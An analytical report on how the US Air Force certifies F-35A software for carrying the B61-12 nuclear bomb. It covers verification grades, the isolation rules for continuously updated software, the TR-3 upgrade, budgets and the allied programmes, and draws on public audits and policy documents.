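GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) found that US F-35s were mission capable 44 percent of the time in fiscal 2025, down from 67 percent four years earlier, and fully mission capable 25 percent of the time, down from 38 percent. Air Force officials blamed the fiscal 2025 decline partly on new jets that arrived unable to perform missions because of the software delays, as well as on scarce parts and corrosion.

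In September 2026, senior Air Force officials nonetheless praised the aircraft's combat performance in the Middle East (Ceder, 2026, *F-35 proved combat readiness during Middle East deployments, Air Force officials say*). This is weak evidence about TR-3, because Bloomberg's March report implied that the jets flying over Iran did not have the upgrade yet.

TR-2 and TR-3 jets will fly side by side for years. TR-3 jets made up about a fifth of the 812 F-35s that the US services had received by September 2025. *FRCE Delivers First F-35Bs with Technology Refresh-3 Upgrades* (Satam, 2026) reports that a Navy depot finished converting its first F-35Bs from TR-2 only in mid-2026. *Snapshot* (Thomas, 2026) reports that fewer than 30 percent of Britain's F-35Bs had the configuration for Block 4 that June. The programme intended 30R08 to be the last release for TR-2, though it had not ruled out another.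 The version that the nuclear verifiers examined therefore belongs to a series that is near its end. Moving the nuclear mission to TR-3 raises further certification questions because the hardware changes as well as the software.

### Faster updates or better testing?

There are good reasons to update a fighter's software often. Opponents build new radars and missiles, and mission data can cover only some of what the aircraft needs in response. Security may be the stronger reason. DOT&E found further cyber weaknesses in the F-35 in fiscal 2025, even though testers managed only three of nine planned cyber tests and could use only aircraft that will never fly again. Attackers can keep studying the software while it is frozen, and a weakness in the flight program remains in every jet until new software arrives, which took more than three years in the case of 30R08.

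The testers object that the programme adopted frequent releases without the testing that makes them safe, but they do not argue for a return to large blocks. The GAO recommends the rapid cycles of design, testing and production that leading companies use. It similarly faults the F-35 programme for adopting only parts of this method and making too little use of digital models that developers can test in simulation. Masiello largely conceded the point when he wrote that software complexity had "outpaced available integration and test capacity". He promises to expand that capacity and to improve how the programme develops and tests software. His new schedule will help only if he does, because a fixed date alone gives the testers less time whenever the developers run late.

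For nuclear certification, the broken functions matter more than the missed dates. DOT&E's public reports do not mention any fault in the F-35's nuclear functions, but they show that for at least five years, work on one software function has repeatedly damaged another. A new release therefore has to be checked even if the developer says it does not change the nuclear code.

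## Which software changes reopen a nuclear certification?

Some software changes require an independent team to verify the software again, some require only retesting by the developer, and some require only a letter. The requirement depends mainly on whether the change could affect a critical signal. The Air Force Safety Center makes that judgement, and its guidelines cover some changes that look harmless, such as a new compiler.

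### From proposal to listing

The Air Force monitors certified aircraft in service for changes and defects. Under the Department of the Air Force's certification instruction, an aircraft must restart the certification process after any change that alters its certification status. A defect can have the same result, because fixing it means modifying the aircraft.

The programme office first prepares a Nuclear Certification Impact Statement, which describes the change and estimates its effect on the aircraft's compatibility with the bomb, the nuclear safety design, the safety rules, the technical orders, training and inspections. If the change involves a component on the path of a critical signal, or one that interfaces with such a component, the office must include an analysis of the signals detailed enough to show which ones the update may affect.

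The statement is due at least 45 days before the office invites bids for the work, or before an "equivalent program milestone". Any effect on nuclear certification should therefore be considered before anyone writes the new code. The instruction does not define the equivalent milestone for a routine release under an existing contract. For such a release, 45 days would be a quarter of a six-month cycle.

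The programme manager decides whether a change might affect the certification and therefore whether to file a statement. The Nuclear Weapons Center helps with this decision "as necessary", but it may never hear of a change that the manager wrongly considers irrelevant. This is a weak point for the F-35, since testers have repeatedly found that work on one function damaged another. The Master Nuclear Certification List provides some protection, because a version that skipped the process would not match any entry.

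If the bodies that review the statement all agree no action is necessary, the Nuclear Weapons Center sends the manager a "no impact" letter, and the process ends apart from any administrative work such as updating the list. If any of them disagrees, the change needs its own Certification Requirements Plan. The Center drafts a basic version, the programme office adds how and when it will complete the tasks, and all the bodies concerned sign it. If the modification changes during development, the office has to update the plan.

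The plan can repeat only part of the original certification. The Nuclear Weapons Center and Sandia decide whether to retest the equipment that monitors and controls the bomb. The Nuclear Weapon System Surety Group may find that the existing safety rules are still adequate. A significant modification can also reopen the operational half of the certification. The command that flies the mission and the Safety Center decide together whether a new initial inspection is necessary. For example, an update that changed the order in which a pilot operates the nuclear controls would probably require new manuals and training, even if the code had no faults.

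The programme office then does the tests and analysis and reports the safety results, including any shortfalls and the risks that managers have accepted, in a Nuclear Surety Evaluation. Once every task is complete, the Nuclear Weapons Center adds the new version to the list, ahead of the usual monthly update if operations require it. The new version reaches units through a time compliance technical order, an instruction to make a specific modification within a set period. The command must authorise the release and can attach restrictions.

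In a 2025 supplement for its Warner Robins maintenance depot, the Department of the Air Force tells staff to treat an item as not certified if any character of its identification differs from the list of certified items, until someone resolves the discrepancy. Staff identify most software by a program number and a part number, but for the F-35A they use the "software data loadout", presumably the complete set of files for the aircraft. The supplement covers only that depot and deals mainly with support equipment. If units check aircraft the same way, even a harmless update would leave a jet uncertified until the list included the new version.

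Data as well as code can require certification. The Department of the Air Force counts scripts, configuration files and data files as software in its software manual if they affect how the weapon system operates. The F-35's mission data files appear to fit this definition, but they would need nuclear safety certification only if they affected the nuclear functions. Mission planning software is exempt even though it prepares targeting data, because the operator shows human intent by entering that data into the weapon system.

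### Three grades of checking

The Safety Center chooses between three grades of verification for software. The manual's triggers for each are guidelines, so the Center has some discretion.

**Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis** is the most demanding of the three grades. The verifiers have to show that the software performs its nuclear functions correctly and does nothing else that could contribute to a safety violation. They also look for sabotage, whereas verifiers in the other two grades assume that any fault is accidental. They write their own tests for hidden or unintended actions, and they keep the code and tools in a system that records every change so that its author cannot later deny making it. They report any signs of sabotage directly to the Safety Center. Their defect reports should not reveal which test exposed the problem.

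The rules on independence from the developer apply in full. Verifiers may share a laboratory with the developer only with a justification and government-approved oversight, and the two may not use it at the same time. This seems to prohibit the F-35A arrangement, in which Lockheed Martin's engineers ran the test equipment, although the Department of Defense Inspector General still wanted clearer rules.

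Cross-check analysis applies to nuclear critical software, software that validates a critical signal, and software that protects the weapon system without any human involvement. It also applies to any software in the same memory partition as nuclear critical software, even if it has nothing to do with the bomb, because it could overwrite memory that the nuclear functions use. Putting the two on separate cores of one processor is generally not enough, since the cores usually share some memory.

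When a developer changes software that needs this analysis, the verifiers have to analyse every component that interfaces with the modified software, as well as the changed lines. A one-line fix to a component with many connections could therefore take more work than a larger change to an isolated one.

**Nuclear Safety Analysis and Technical Evaluation** has the narrower purpose of confirming that the software meets the nuclear safety requirements. The verifiers must be just as independent of the developer, but they may use the developer's test procedures as long as they do not give the developer their updated versions. They may also use the developer's laboratory without a special justification, but not at the same time as the developer. This grade applies to software that passes targeting data around the aircraft, supplies navigation information or tests nuclear components, and to purpose-built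 software that relays critical signals.

**Nuclear safety regression testing** is the lightest grade, and the developer can do it with its own tools and laboratory. It checks whether a change elsewhere has disturbed the critical signals. It is allowed only if the developer is not changing nuclear code and the Safety Center has independently decided that the change is unlikely to affect the nuclear functions or the certification.

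The testing is selective but can be extensive. The developer has to run every existing qualification test that checks whether critical signals operate only when authorised, whether commands to make the weapon safe always work, or whether the changed software interfaces correctly with the nuclear software. The tests should concentrate on the interfaces, because a test of the whole system can miss errors there. The final run has to use production-equivalent hardware.

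This arrangement saves a great deal of work but relies on the developer having good regression tests. The Pentagon's operational testers judged the F-35 programme's ordinary regression testing inadequate. The nuclear tests may be better, but the published record does not show whether they are. The main independent safeguard is the Safety Center's decision beforehand, which depends on an accurate impact statement.

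The triggers can overlap. A component that relays an encrypted critical signal without interpreting it could qualify for technical evaluation because it is purpose-built relay software, or for regression testing because it cannot affect the signal. The Air Force may intend independent verifiers to check such a component when it is new and the developer to retest it after updates, but the manual is unclear. A complex update can also need different grades for different components.

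### Six hypothetical changes

The table shows the most likely result for each change, although the Safety Center could ask for more.

| Change | Likely check | Who does it | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| New display symbols in an isolated component | Automated regression tests, without a new certification, if the Safety Center has approved the isolation | Developer | The component cannot send data or commands to the nuclear critical software |
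| Unchanged nuclear component recompiled in a new build | Regression testing, with evidence that the component is identical to the certified one | Developer | Rebuilding could alter the component even though its source code is the same |
| Changed compiler for nuclear critical software | Cross-check analysis focused on the compiler's effects | Independent verifiers | The same source code may produce different machine instructions |
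| Nuclear critical software moved to a new processor | Cross-check analysis focused on the effects of the move | Independent verifiers | The same program may behave differently on new hardware |
| Software that merges two navigation sources | Most likely cross-check analysis | Independent verifiers | An error could affect the validation of the target's location |
| Several harmless changes over several releases | Regression testing, or independent verification if the Safety Center requires it | Developer or independent verifiers | The changes may have a combined effect |

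A change to the display symbols gets the lightest treatment only because the component is isolated, under strict conditions that the next section explains. Without approved isolation, the programme office would have to assess the change for nuclear impact, and the developer would probably have to do regression testing.

The symbols also must not be part of the nuclear display, which has its own safety rules. The pilot needs a dedicated display, or a fixed area of a display, to monitor the weapon. A label may appear beside a button only when the button can start a function. Pressing the same button again must not turn "LOCK" into "UNLOCK". A screen redesign could break one of these rules without changing how the software transmits a critical signal.

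The difference between recompiling a component and changing its compiler comes from how developers build software. A compiler translates each source file into machine instructions, and a linker then joins the results into one program. If another part of the program grows, the linker may move the unchanged nuclear component to a new memory address. The finished program then no longer matches the certified one bit for bit, but the developer can still compare the nuclear component from before linking with its certified counterpart. This is probably what the Department of the Air Force means when it suggests comparing "intermediate build steps".

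A new compiler can make even that comparison fail, because it may translate the same source code into different instructions. For example, software must overwrite the prearm pattern after sending it, but some compilers remove an instruction that writes to memory if the program never reads that memory again. The pattern would then stay in memory, and a reviewer who read only the source code would miss the problem because the overwrite would still be there.

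The Air Force does not require compilers to be certified. It asks developers to use mature tools from reputable suppliers and to buy them without revealing their nuclear purpose, so that nobody can plant malicious code in them. A new compiler requires more independent verification, which gives programmes a reason to keep an old one for years.

Software for two independent navigation sources, such as an inertial system and a radar, may not even need a technical evaluation if the aircraft combines their data. The software that combines the data would most likely need the full cross-check analysis. The Air Force treats validation of the target's location as a critical signal because it must happen before the weapon's fuzing mechanism is enabled. Two independent sources can expose each other's errors, but a fault in the combining software could corrupt the result even when both sources are correct.

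The rule on accumulated changes addresses a weakness in judging each update separately. If each release had an independent 1 percent chance of introducing an undetected fault that affected a critical signal, the chance of at least one such fault after ten releases would be almost 10 percent. Changes can also interact. One release might use up spare processing time and another might send more messages over a shared connection. Either could be harmless alone, but together they might delay a command to make the weapon safe.

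The Safety Center can therefore require regression testing for a combination of changes, even across several releases. Where it has allowed continuous delivery of isolated software, it can also require new independent verification of unchanged nuclear software. The manual does not set a number of releases or an amount of changed code that triggers either step. The Center has to keep track of how much the aircraft's software has changed since the version it last examined.

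### Does TR-3 count as a new processor?

TR-3 replaces the F-35's core processors, and the software version that the nuclear verifiers reported on in 2021 was for the older TR-2 hardware. If the nuclear critical software runs on the computers that TR-3 replaces, moving it to the new ones should require a new cross-check analysis. This is an inference from the manual. The public record does not show which computers run the nuclear software or how the Air Force has handled certification for TR-3 jets.

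The nuclear functions might instead run on a separate unit that TR-3 does not change. The new-processor rule would then not apply to them, but the new computers would probably still exchange data with that unit, so at least regression testing would be likely. TR-3 also includes a new cockpit display, which could trigger the rules for nuclear controls and displays. A "no impact" letter for the whole upgrade therefore seems very unlikely.

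The manual allows verifiers to concentrate on the effects of moving to a new processor, so they may not have to repeat all of the original work. That would help most if the software stayed the same, but the programme kept changing the early TR-3 versions. Verifiers must also run the final verification on production-equivalent hardware or a simulation shown to be equivalent, so the shortage of TR-3 processors could have delayed nuclear verification as well as ordinary testing.

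The Air Force seems to intend to certify TR-3 aircraft. In March 2024, Air Combat Command told Breaking Defense that it expected all the service's F-35As to reach a nuclear-certified configuration "in the future", regardless of production lot. That would include jets built with TR-3.

### The ban on partial releases

In July 2024 the Pentagon accepted TR-3 jets with some combat functions disabled, expecting Lockheed Martin to supply them later. But for nuclear certification, the manual allows a programme office to submit a final configuration only if the configuration meets every nuclear safety requirement, except any for which the office has an approved deviation.

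The Department of the Air Force also warns programmes not to expect separate certification of individual components. A component that is safe by itself may become unsafe when it shares a processor or memory with others. Verified components should still have their own entries on the Master Nuclear Certification List where possible, because this makes it easier to see why an entry has changed.

Despite the ban, the programme can do some of the checking before the end, because developers can deliver software in increments during development and verifiers can submit their findings in stages. The verifiers still have to evaluate the version that the programme office expects the Safety Center to certify. If the developer fixes a defect during verification, some earlier results may no longer apply. The manual's verification chapters explain how to report defects but do not specify how much testing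 to repeat after a fix.

A "partial" release is one with known defects or issues that may need an update before certification. A release that lacks a planned conventional weapon might still qualify if everything it contains works safely. Postponed capabilities in the F-35 programme are therefore less of an obstacle than the release of software with known faults. The Safety Center may also reject a release for known issues that do not affect nuclear safety, although those that do carry particular weight under the manual.

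Under the Department of the Air Force's certification instruction, the Air Force can release software for conventional missions or training before nuclear certification is complete. A truncated release could therefore be useful to a squadron long before it was acceptable for nuclear operations.

Postponing a fix also creates much more work in nuclear critical software than elsewhere in the flight program, where developers can often include the fix in the next release with ordinary testing. A later fix to the nuclear code requires another impact statement and more independent verification, including analysis of every component that interfaces with the modified software. The manual therefore makes programme offices responsible for designing their systems so that the components that affect critical signals need as few updates as possible.

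## Can a frozen nuclear part sit inside an aircraft that keeps changing?

The Air Force says yes, under strict conditions. Since August 2022 it has let a programme regularly update the rest of an aircraft's software without a new nuclear safety certification each time, if nothing in the changing software can affect the nuclear part. The conditions are in Attachment 2, a four-page addition to the software manual. They make sense as engineering, but they may require the nuclear part to be more isolated than it is on the F-35.

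### What may change continuously

The Department of the Air Force lets developers plan a release in long stages or write it in small increments, and automate much of the process. Continuous delivery puts software into service once the developer and the programme office have tested it, but an independent organisation must also verify nuclear critical software. Frequent automatic releases would reach squadrons without passing through the verifiers or the Safety Center, so Attachment 2 bans continuous delivery of nuclear critical software for operational use. Aviation regulators in the United States and Europe also prescribe independent checking, as does the US regulator of nuclear power plants.

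The ban also covers any other software that needs one of the two independent grades of verification. This includes software that supplies navigation information or passes targeting data around the aircraft, even when it is not nuclear critical. The ban might not cover software for the radios or for an air-to-air missile.

Normally the Safety Center has to judge each update and decide whether the developer's regression tests are enough. Under Attachment 2, the Center and the verifiers judge the aircraft's design and the release process once, and later updates to the isolated software can then go ahead without separate certification.

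### Keeping the changing software out

The nuclear software must be partitioned from the rest of the aircraft's software, so that a bug elsewhere cannot overwrite its memory. The designers can put it on a separate processor, or they can use an operating system that gives each program its own region of memory and stops it from writing anywhere else. The Air Force uses ARINC 653 as its reference point, an avionics standard for operating systems that separate programs in processor time as well as in memory. Without separation in time, a program could slow another down by using too much of the processor, even if it could not touch the other program's memory.

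Even with a partition, one program can cause errors in another by sending it bad data. Attachment 2 therefore forbids the nuclear software to receive any data or commands from continuously delivered software. The manual is less strict about some other equipment. It lets nuclear software accept data from flight controls or motion sensors that the Air Force has not certified, as long as the nuclear software validates every message down to the individual bit. Validation can catch a malformed message but may miss a wrong value in the correct format, which is probably why it is not enough when the sending software will keep changing after verification.

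The nuclear software may still send out information that other systems may need, such as whether the weapon is in a safe state. It must send this data without waiting for a request, since a request would be an incoming message. The data must also travel over a connection that physically works in only one direction. A "moderated" bus does not qualify. The manual does not define the term, but it presumably means a shared connection on which a controller decides which device may transmit, so that some traffic flows both ways. The Air Force is concerned that a change to the outside software could alter how such an interface behaves.

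Some critical signals have to leave the nuclear software's immediate control on their way to the weapon. The aircraft must encrypt them, and the software outside must be unable to decrypt them. Whatever encrypts them counts as part of the signal's path, so it belongs to the frozen part too.

But encryption does not guarantee that a command arrives, and losing the command that makes the bomb safe would itself be dangerous. Designers therefore cannot send that command through continuously updated software, however good the encryption is.

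### Checking the releases

Even if the partitions work perfectly in flight, the installation process could write to the wrong place on the ground, so the verifiers review the release process as well as the aircraft. They must confirm that the process does not change the nuclear software and cannot put unknown or malicious code into memory that the nuclear software shares. The manual also requires the aircraft to use secure methods, such as cryptographic checks at start-up, to ensure that it runs only trusted applications. It further requires nuclear software to return to a safe state if it detects an unauthorised change to its code while running.

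Every release must then go through nuclear safety regression testing automatically. The tests concentrate on the interfaces between the two kinds of software and on any hardware they share. If the tests take too long, the programme should pay for more test capacity rather than cut tests to meet a release date. The verifiers check the overall test process at each new release of the nuclear software, but they do not have to review every change the developer makes to the tests in between.

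The first release under this arrangement still goes through the whole certification process, and so does any later change to the nuclear software. Most of the design conditions use "should", while the requirements for independent reviews and automated tests use "shall". Compliance with the attachment as a whole is mandatory, so the difference may not matter much, but it could let the Safety Center accept a design that achieves the same isolation in another way.

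### Is the isolation argument sound?

The reasoning behind Attachment 2 has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The programme has found every component that can affect a critical signal.
2. Nothing outside those components can alter them, send them anything or deprive them of something they need.
3. Each later release leaves this isolation intact.
4. The evidence about the nuclear part therefore stays valid, whatever changes elsewhere.

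The Air Force refuses to certify components one at a time because they may interact. Attachment 2 is consistent with that refusal only because it requires the designers to remove the interactions first. The conclusion follows from the premises, but each premise is open to doubt.

Finding every relevant component is difficult because influence can be indirect. For example, a frequently updated radar program might send position fixes to a navigation program, which combines them with other data and passes the result to the nuclear software. The navigation program is not continuously delivered, so its messages to the nuclear software are not forbidden, but a radar update could change what they contain. The specific conditions mention only direct messages, but the verifiers should catch this indirect effect in their general review, because they must confirm that the changing software cannot affect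 the nuclear software in any way.

Updated software can also affect the nuclear part through the pilot. Suppose the nuclear software correctly reports that the weapon is still prearmed, but an updated display program shows it as safe. No data has flowed back into the nuclear part, but the pilot may fail to send a necessary command. The manual's rules for nuclear displays reduce this danger, but they fully protect the pilot only if the display software is also frozen, and Attachment 2 does not explicitly state that it is.

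Complete separation is also unlikely in practice, because an aircraft's systems share hardware to save weight and space. The Air Force acknowledges this by requiring tests of shared equipment such as network controllers, which may handle both critical signals and ordinary data. The nuclear software gives make-safe commands priority but may not control every queue they pass through, so heavier traffic through a shared controller could delay them.

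If an operating system enforces the partition, the case for isolation also depends on that operating system. The Department of the Air Force does not require developers to analyse the operating system's source code if the product is mature enough. It must have been on the market for at least five years. Over the last five years, the supplier must have changed the core of the scheduler, which shares out processor time, less than twice a year on average. The supplier must also have fixed defects and added functions at least once a year. A long service record is good evidence about common faults but much weaker evidence about the rare ones that matter here. Separate processors avoid much of this problem, so they make a stronger case for isolation than partitions on one processor.

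### Why accumulated changes matter

The Safety Center can demand new verification of unchanged nuclear software after many other changes. It would not need this power if the isolation were perfect, because no number of changes elsewhere could then affect the nuclear software. The Air Force evidently expects that the isolation may be imperfect or may erode.

An example with invented numbers shows why that is reasonable. Say there is a one in a thousand chance that the reviewers missed a path into the nuclear software and, if they did, a one in a thousand chance that the later releases, taken together, would send an accidental prearm command through it. The combined probability is one in a million, which is the Air Force's entire allowance for such commands. Every release adds to the second probability, while the first stays roughly the same until somebody examines the design again.

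The verifiers return when the nuclear software changes, but a well-designed nuclear part seldom needs to change. The better the isolation works, the longer the aircraft may go without an independent check, while the developer keeps revising both the surrounding software and the tests. A maximum interval between checks, in years or releases, would solve this, but the manual does not set one.

The exemption removes the need for a new nuclear safety design certification with each update, but that is only one of the four parts of design certification. An update could still affect the electrical compatibility of the aircraft and bomb, or make a step in a technical order wrong. Even an isolated update might need a new entry on the Master Nuclear Certification List before units could use it.

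### Does the F-35 fit?

The F-35A's certification does not show that the aircraft meets these conditions. The Department of Defense Inspector General noted that the verification followed the March 2020 edition of the manual, which predates Attachment 2. The aircraft's basic design is older still. If the F-35 fits the framework, it is because its designers had already chosen a similar structure for other reasons.

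There are some signs that the F-35A's designers isolated the nuclear software from the rest. Lockheed Martin gave the verifiers the source code for the nuclear role without giving them full access to the other code, so it could at least tell the two apart. This is only weak evidence, because it concerns how the company organises its source files, and programs from different files can still share memory when they run on the aircraft.

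The manual provides better, though indirect, evidence. It calls for a design process that isolates the functions critical to surety from all others, and any real-time operating system must provide partitions equivalent to those of ARINC 653. The Department of the Air Force does not list either requirement among the changes it made in August 2022, so both probably applied to the F-35A. Unless the programme obtained a deviation, the aircraft's nuclear software is probably behind some kind of partition. But a partition satisfies only one of the conditions for continuous delivery, and the nuclear software could still receive messages from many other programs.

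The verifiers' report refers to the relevant "software implementations", in the plural, and to specialists from each area of the software. The nuclear functions may therefore be spread across several areas, or exchange data with them. The involvement of all the specialists could also be explained by thoroughness, since a careful team would want to question them in any case.

Sensor fusion is a stronger reason for doubt. The F-35 combines data from its radar, cameras and other sensors into a single picture for the pilot, which requires its programs to share a lot of information. This may not matter if the nuclear software ignores the combined picture, but the nuclear functions still need navigation data to validate the target's location. If some of that data comes from sensors whose software Block 4 will keep changing, the rule against incoming messages becomes hard to meet. The programme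 would have to freeze those sensors' software too, or give the nuclear functions a separate source of navigation data.

Testers repeatedly found that work on one function had broken another, which shows that the F-35's conventional software is tightly connected. These findings do not show whether any of those connections reach the nuclear part, but they make the automated tests on every release more important, and the programme is already short of test capacity. Even a suitable design might therefore not be enough to make continuous delivery practical.

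Official statements do not settle the question. Air Combat Command told Breaking Defense that it expected all its F-35As to reach a nuclear-certified configuration, but it declined to discuss operational details. The Air Force could bring the jets to that configuration by isolating the nuclear software or by certifying a newer release from time to time.

The evidence suggests that the F-35A has some separation between its nuclear and conventional software but would need new analysis, and perhaps some redesign, to qualify under Attachment 2. Confidence in this conclusion is low because it depends on a few sentences from the verifiers and on rules the programme may have had permission to break. An aircraft that does not qualify can still receive new software, but the Safety Center has to judge each release separately.

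### The missing new edition

The conditions may change when the Air Force finishes its overdue rewrite of the manual, which had not appeared by July 2026. A January 2024 schedule printed by the Department of Defense Inspector General put the main rewriting conference in May of that year. According to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025), specialists were still working through the text at Kirtland Air Force Base in New Mexico on 4 June 2025, so either the conference slipped by a year or one conference was not enough.

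Little about the draft is public. A photograph caption, the Air Force Safety Center's *DAFMAN 91-119 re-write* (2025), mentions proposed changes to "Section 4.3.1.2". The 2022 edition has no paragraph with that number, so the Air Force has probably reorganised the chapter on verification or added detail to it. The caption does not indicate what will happen to continuous delivery.

Segura reported that the new edition should give programmes more flexibility and give commanders the information and authority to make informed decisions. Colonel Lazar of the Safety Center told the participants that his team wanted to help them meet the Pentagon's standards "without slowing you down". These aims might mean looser conditions for updating software outside the nuclear part, or only clearer instructions for meeting the present ones.

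The new edition will also need a different legal basis. Attachment 2 justifies its ban partly by the intent of a Pentagon directive that the Pentagon has since replaced with an instruction. The ban still applies because it is also an Air Force requirement. But the Pentagon wants surety and cybersecurity risks to be managed together under the newer instruction, and the two can conflict over software updates. Isolating the nuclear part makes it harder to attack, but any weakness inside it takes longer to fix if the software is frozen.

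Pressure for speed is growing across the Pentagon, now also called the Department of War (DoW). DoW's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), a department-wide instruction that took effect on 8 September, sets policy for modernising military software and encourages the reuse of existing code to deliver new capabilities faster. A general policy like this would presumably not override the specific rules for nuclear surety, but it gives programme offices another reason to keep as much of their software as possible outside the nuclear part.

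## What happens to nuclear-tasked aircraft when the rest of the fleet updates?

A nuclear-tasked F-35A has to keep its certified software until the Air Force certifies a newer version, even if the rest of the fleet has already updated. The Air Force has budgeted since 2019 for certifying later versions. It does not appear to have announced certifying any of them, and the public record does not show which version the nuclear squadrons fly today.

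### Certified squadrons and certified jets

Goemaere told Breaking Defense in March 2024 that only designated units held both halves of the certification, but he did not name them. The War Zone thought the 48th Fighter Wing at RAF Lakenheath in England would probably be one of them. Air Combat Command expected all the Air Force's F-35As to reach a certified configuration. Even if they do, most will never have a nuclear role, because only designated squadrons will have the trained people, the facilities and access to the bombs.

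The certified configuration includes equipment as well as software. The U.S. Air Force's *F-35 Squadrons* (2019), a budget request to Congress, lists new wiring for a nuclear consent switch and another switch for selecting the mission. Before the certification, the Air Force said that only units with a nuclear mission would get the necessary hardware and staff, according to Air Force Times' *The F-35 is one step closer to carrying nuclear bombs. What's next?* That seems to conflict with Air Combat Command's later statement about all F-35As. The Air Force may have changed its plan, or it may count jets as in a certified configuration before they get the last mission-specific parts.

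Defense Daily's *Air Force Aims For F-35 Nuclear Certification in January* warned that the Air Force could reach its certification date before it had suitable jets. The October 2023 certification date therefore does not show how many aircraft could carry the bomb then.

### The plan for later versions

The 2019 request includes money for "delta" certification, which presumably covers only the differences from an already certified configuration. The U.S. Air Force planned it for Lot 14 jets, which would have additional nuclear hardware and software, and Lot 15 jets, which would be the first with TR-3. The work was due to run from mid-2019 to September 2024, and Lockheed Martin's share for the first two years was $26.5 million. The Air Force planned to start paying for recertification more than four years before it finished the original certification.

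The Lot 14 step may have become part of the original certification, because the Safety Center linked the software the verifiers examined to Lot 14.

TR-3 is a larger change. The request describes commercial operating systems, a new messaging architecture, and modified middleware (software that passes messages between programs). If the nuclear functions use this architecture, the verifiers would have to retrace how each critical signal travels through the aircraft.

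The Air Force very probably missed the September 2024 date for TR-3. A year later, DOT&E still knew of no combat-capable TR-3 aircraft in US service, and the verifiers could hardly have finished work on a final configuration that did not yet exist. Nobody raised nuclear certification in the open part of the Senate Armed Services Committee hearing in June 2026, although a closed session followed.

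### The 2025 test drops

Sandia Lab News' *B61-12 flight tests yield positive results* reports that an F-35 from Hill Air Force Base in Utah again dropped inert B61-12s over the Tonopah Test Range in August 2025. The team evaluated three test units in two days of flying and, for the first time with an F-35, brought a test bomb to a set temperature before the flight. Sandia National Laboratories also flew an inert B61-12 on an F-15E in June 2025.

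These were stockpile flight tests, which check whether the bombs in the arsenal still work. They show that an F-35A could carry and release the bomb nearly two years after its certification, but they are not evidence that the Air Force has certified newer software, because a jet still using the 2021 software could have made the same drops. Sandia did not name the software version or say whether the jet had TR-2 or TR-3 computers.

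Neither Sandia nor the Air Force appears to have announced any B61-12 drops from the F-35A in 2026. That may mean little, because Sandia's surveillance lead for the bomb expected more flight testing in 2025 than in any other year in the foreseeable future.

### What the budget shows

According to the 2019 request, nuclear certification work will continue throughout Block 4. The projected cost of the dual-capable project peaks at $106 million in fiscal 2021, then falls to about $12 million a year in 2023 and 2024, with no end date. That $12 million is a rough guide to what the Air Force then expected to spend each year to keep the nuclear role up to date.

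The project was still active in the fiscal 2026 budget request. HigherGov's *F-35 Squadrons*, a summary on a website that compiles government budget data, lists among the project's tasks software regression testing, flight tests, tests of the equipment that monitors and controls the bomb, and updates to the nuclear safety documents. This suggests that the Air Force plans to move its nuclear jets to newer software, because a version that never changed would not need regression testing. The request does not show whether the work succeeded.

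The summary gives no separate figure for the nuclear project. The wider budget line, which also pays for conventional weapons integration and flight data recording, came to $48.4 million in the 2026 request. A year earlier, HigherGov listed forecasts of $48 million to $51 million a year through 2029, so the Air Force treats these activities as a continuing expense. The line cost $149 million in fiscal 2023 and 2024 together, almost three times the $52 million forecast in the 2019 request. Some of the excess may have gone to nuclear certification, but the totals do not show how much.

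The Air Force alone pays for the nuclear work, while the other US services and the partner countries share the cost of the common Block 4 upgrades. Those users therefore have little reason to delay a release while the Air Force checks its nuclear functions.

This evidence does not show which software version the nuclear squadrons fly, and the Master Nuclear Certification List is not public. The squadrons may still have 30P06.041 or a corrected build of it, in which case their software is more than five years old. Alternatively, the Air Force may have moved them to 30R07 or a later version.

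### How do the F-15E and the B-2 compare?

The F-15E and the B-2 also each received B61-12 certification with one named software version, 8.0.1N for the F-15E and P6.2.1 for the B-2. The B-2 completed design certification on 8 July 2022 but still lacked operational certification about fifteen months later, when the Department of Defense Inspector General finished gathering evidence. That wait was already longer than the F-15E or the F-35A needed for the same step. The B-2 had carried nuclear weapons for decades, so inexperience with nuclear weapons cannot be the only reason for a long wait.

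An older aircraft can therefore also spend more than a year with its software frozen while its units prepare. The F-35 differs in how many other users it has. The Air Force has only about twenty B-2s and no other country flies them, so it can update the whole fleet when certification allows. The F-15E fleet is larger and only some of its squadrons have a nuclear role, but the Air Force still controls the software schedule. The F-35 programme has 20 participating countries and more than 1,300 operational aircraft, 832 of them American, according to Masiello's testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee. The nuclear-tasked jets are a small minority, and a release schedule that suited them would delay everyone else.

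The 2022 letters do not show which versions the F-15E and B-2 use now.

### The allies

Allied aircraft must meet the same criteria as American ones, but the Pentagon publishes almost nothing about them. Goemaere told Breaking Defense that US policy prohibits releasing information about NATO partners' dual-capable aircraft. Most of the available evidence therefore comes from the allies' own announcements.

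The Netherlands seems to be the furthest along. In November 2023 the commander of the Dutch Air Combat Command announced that its F-35s had received "initial certification for the deterrence mission". The American certification came within weeks of this, so the Dutch probably relied on much of the same technical evidence. At the time, the Dutch expected to declare full operational capability in early 2024. The War Zone noted that the F-35 would then be able to perform every mission of the Dutch F-16s, including the nuclear one. Masiello told senators in June 2026 that the Netherlands had made the declaration.

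Belgium, Germany and Italy also plan to use F-35As for the nuclear mission. Lockheed Martin presented Belgium's first jet in December 2023. Germany is buying 35, and Jennings reported in March 2024 that its air force welcomed the American certification as a hurdle overcome (*Luftwaffe welcomes F-35 nuclear certification*). These announcements do not show whether any Belgian, German or Italian squadron has since passed its own inspection.

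The United Kingdom is at a much earlier stage. Jennings reported in *UK commits to F-35A for nuclear role* that Prime Minister Keir Starmer had announced plans at the June 2025 NATO summit to buy at least 12 dual-capable F-35As. The jets will replace F-35Bs that Britain had planned to buy, according to Aviation Week's *UK Confirms F-35A Order Plans To Boost Nuclear Mission*. The National Audit Office describes the purchase as an intention. About a year after the announcement, Aviation Week's *UK Still Exploring Requirements For Nuclear F-35A Mission* reported that the government was still working out the fleet size, refuelling needs and operational requirements.

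TR-3 certification matters more to some of these countries than to the United States. Lockheed Martin builds every F-35A from Lot 15 onward with TR-3 computers, so the British and German jets will have them and the Belgian ones almost certainly do. These aircraft cannot use 30P06, because the 30 series runs only on TR-2. The United States must therefore certify a TR-3 configuration before they can take on the nuclear role. The Dutch and Italian fleets include older TR-2 aircraft, which those countries could use for the role instead.

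Even on TR-2, the allies may need their own evidence. If the "US" in 30P06.041-US marks an American build, somebody has to show that the results also hold for the allied builds.

Any delay would keep older aircraft in the nuclear role longer. In 2022 the US Air Force told The War Zone that it had no plans to let NATO F-16s or the German and Italian Tornados use the B61-12's guided tail kit. Those jets can still serve in the role, but without the new bomb's improved accuracy.

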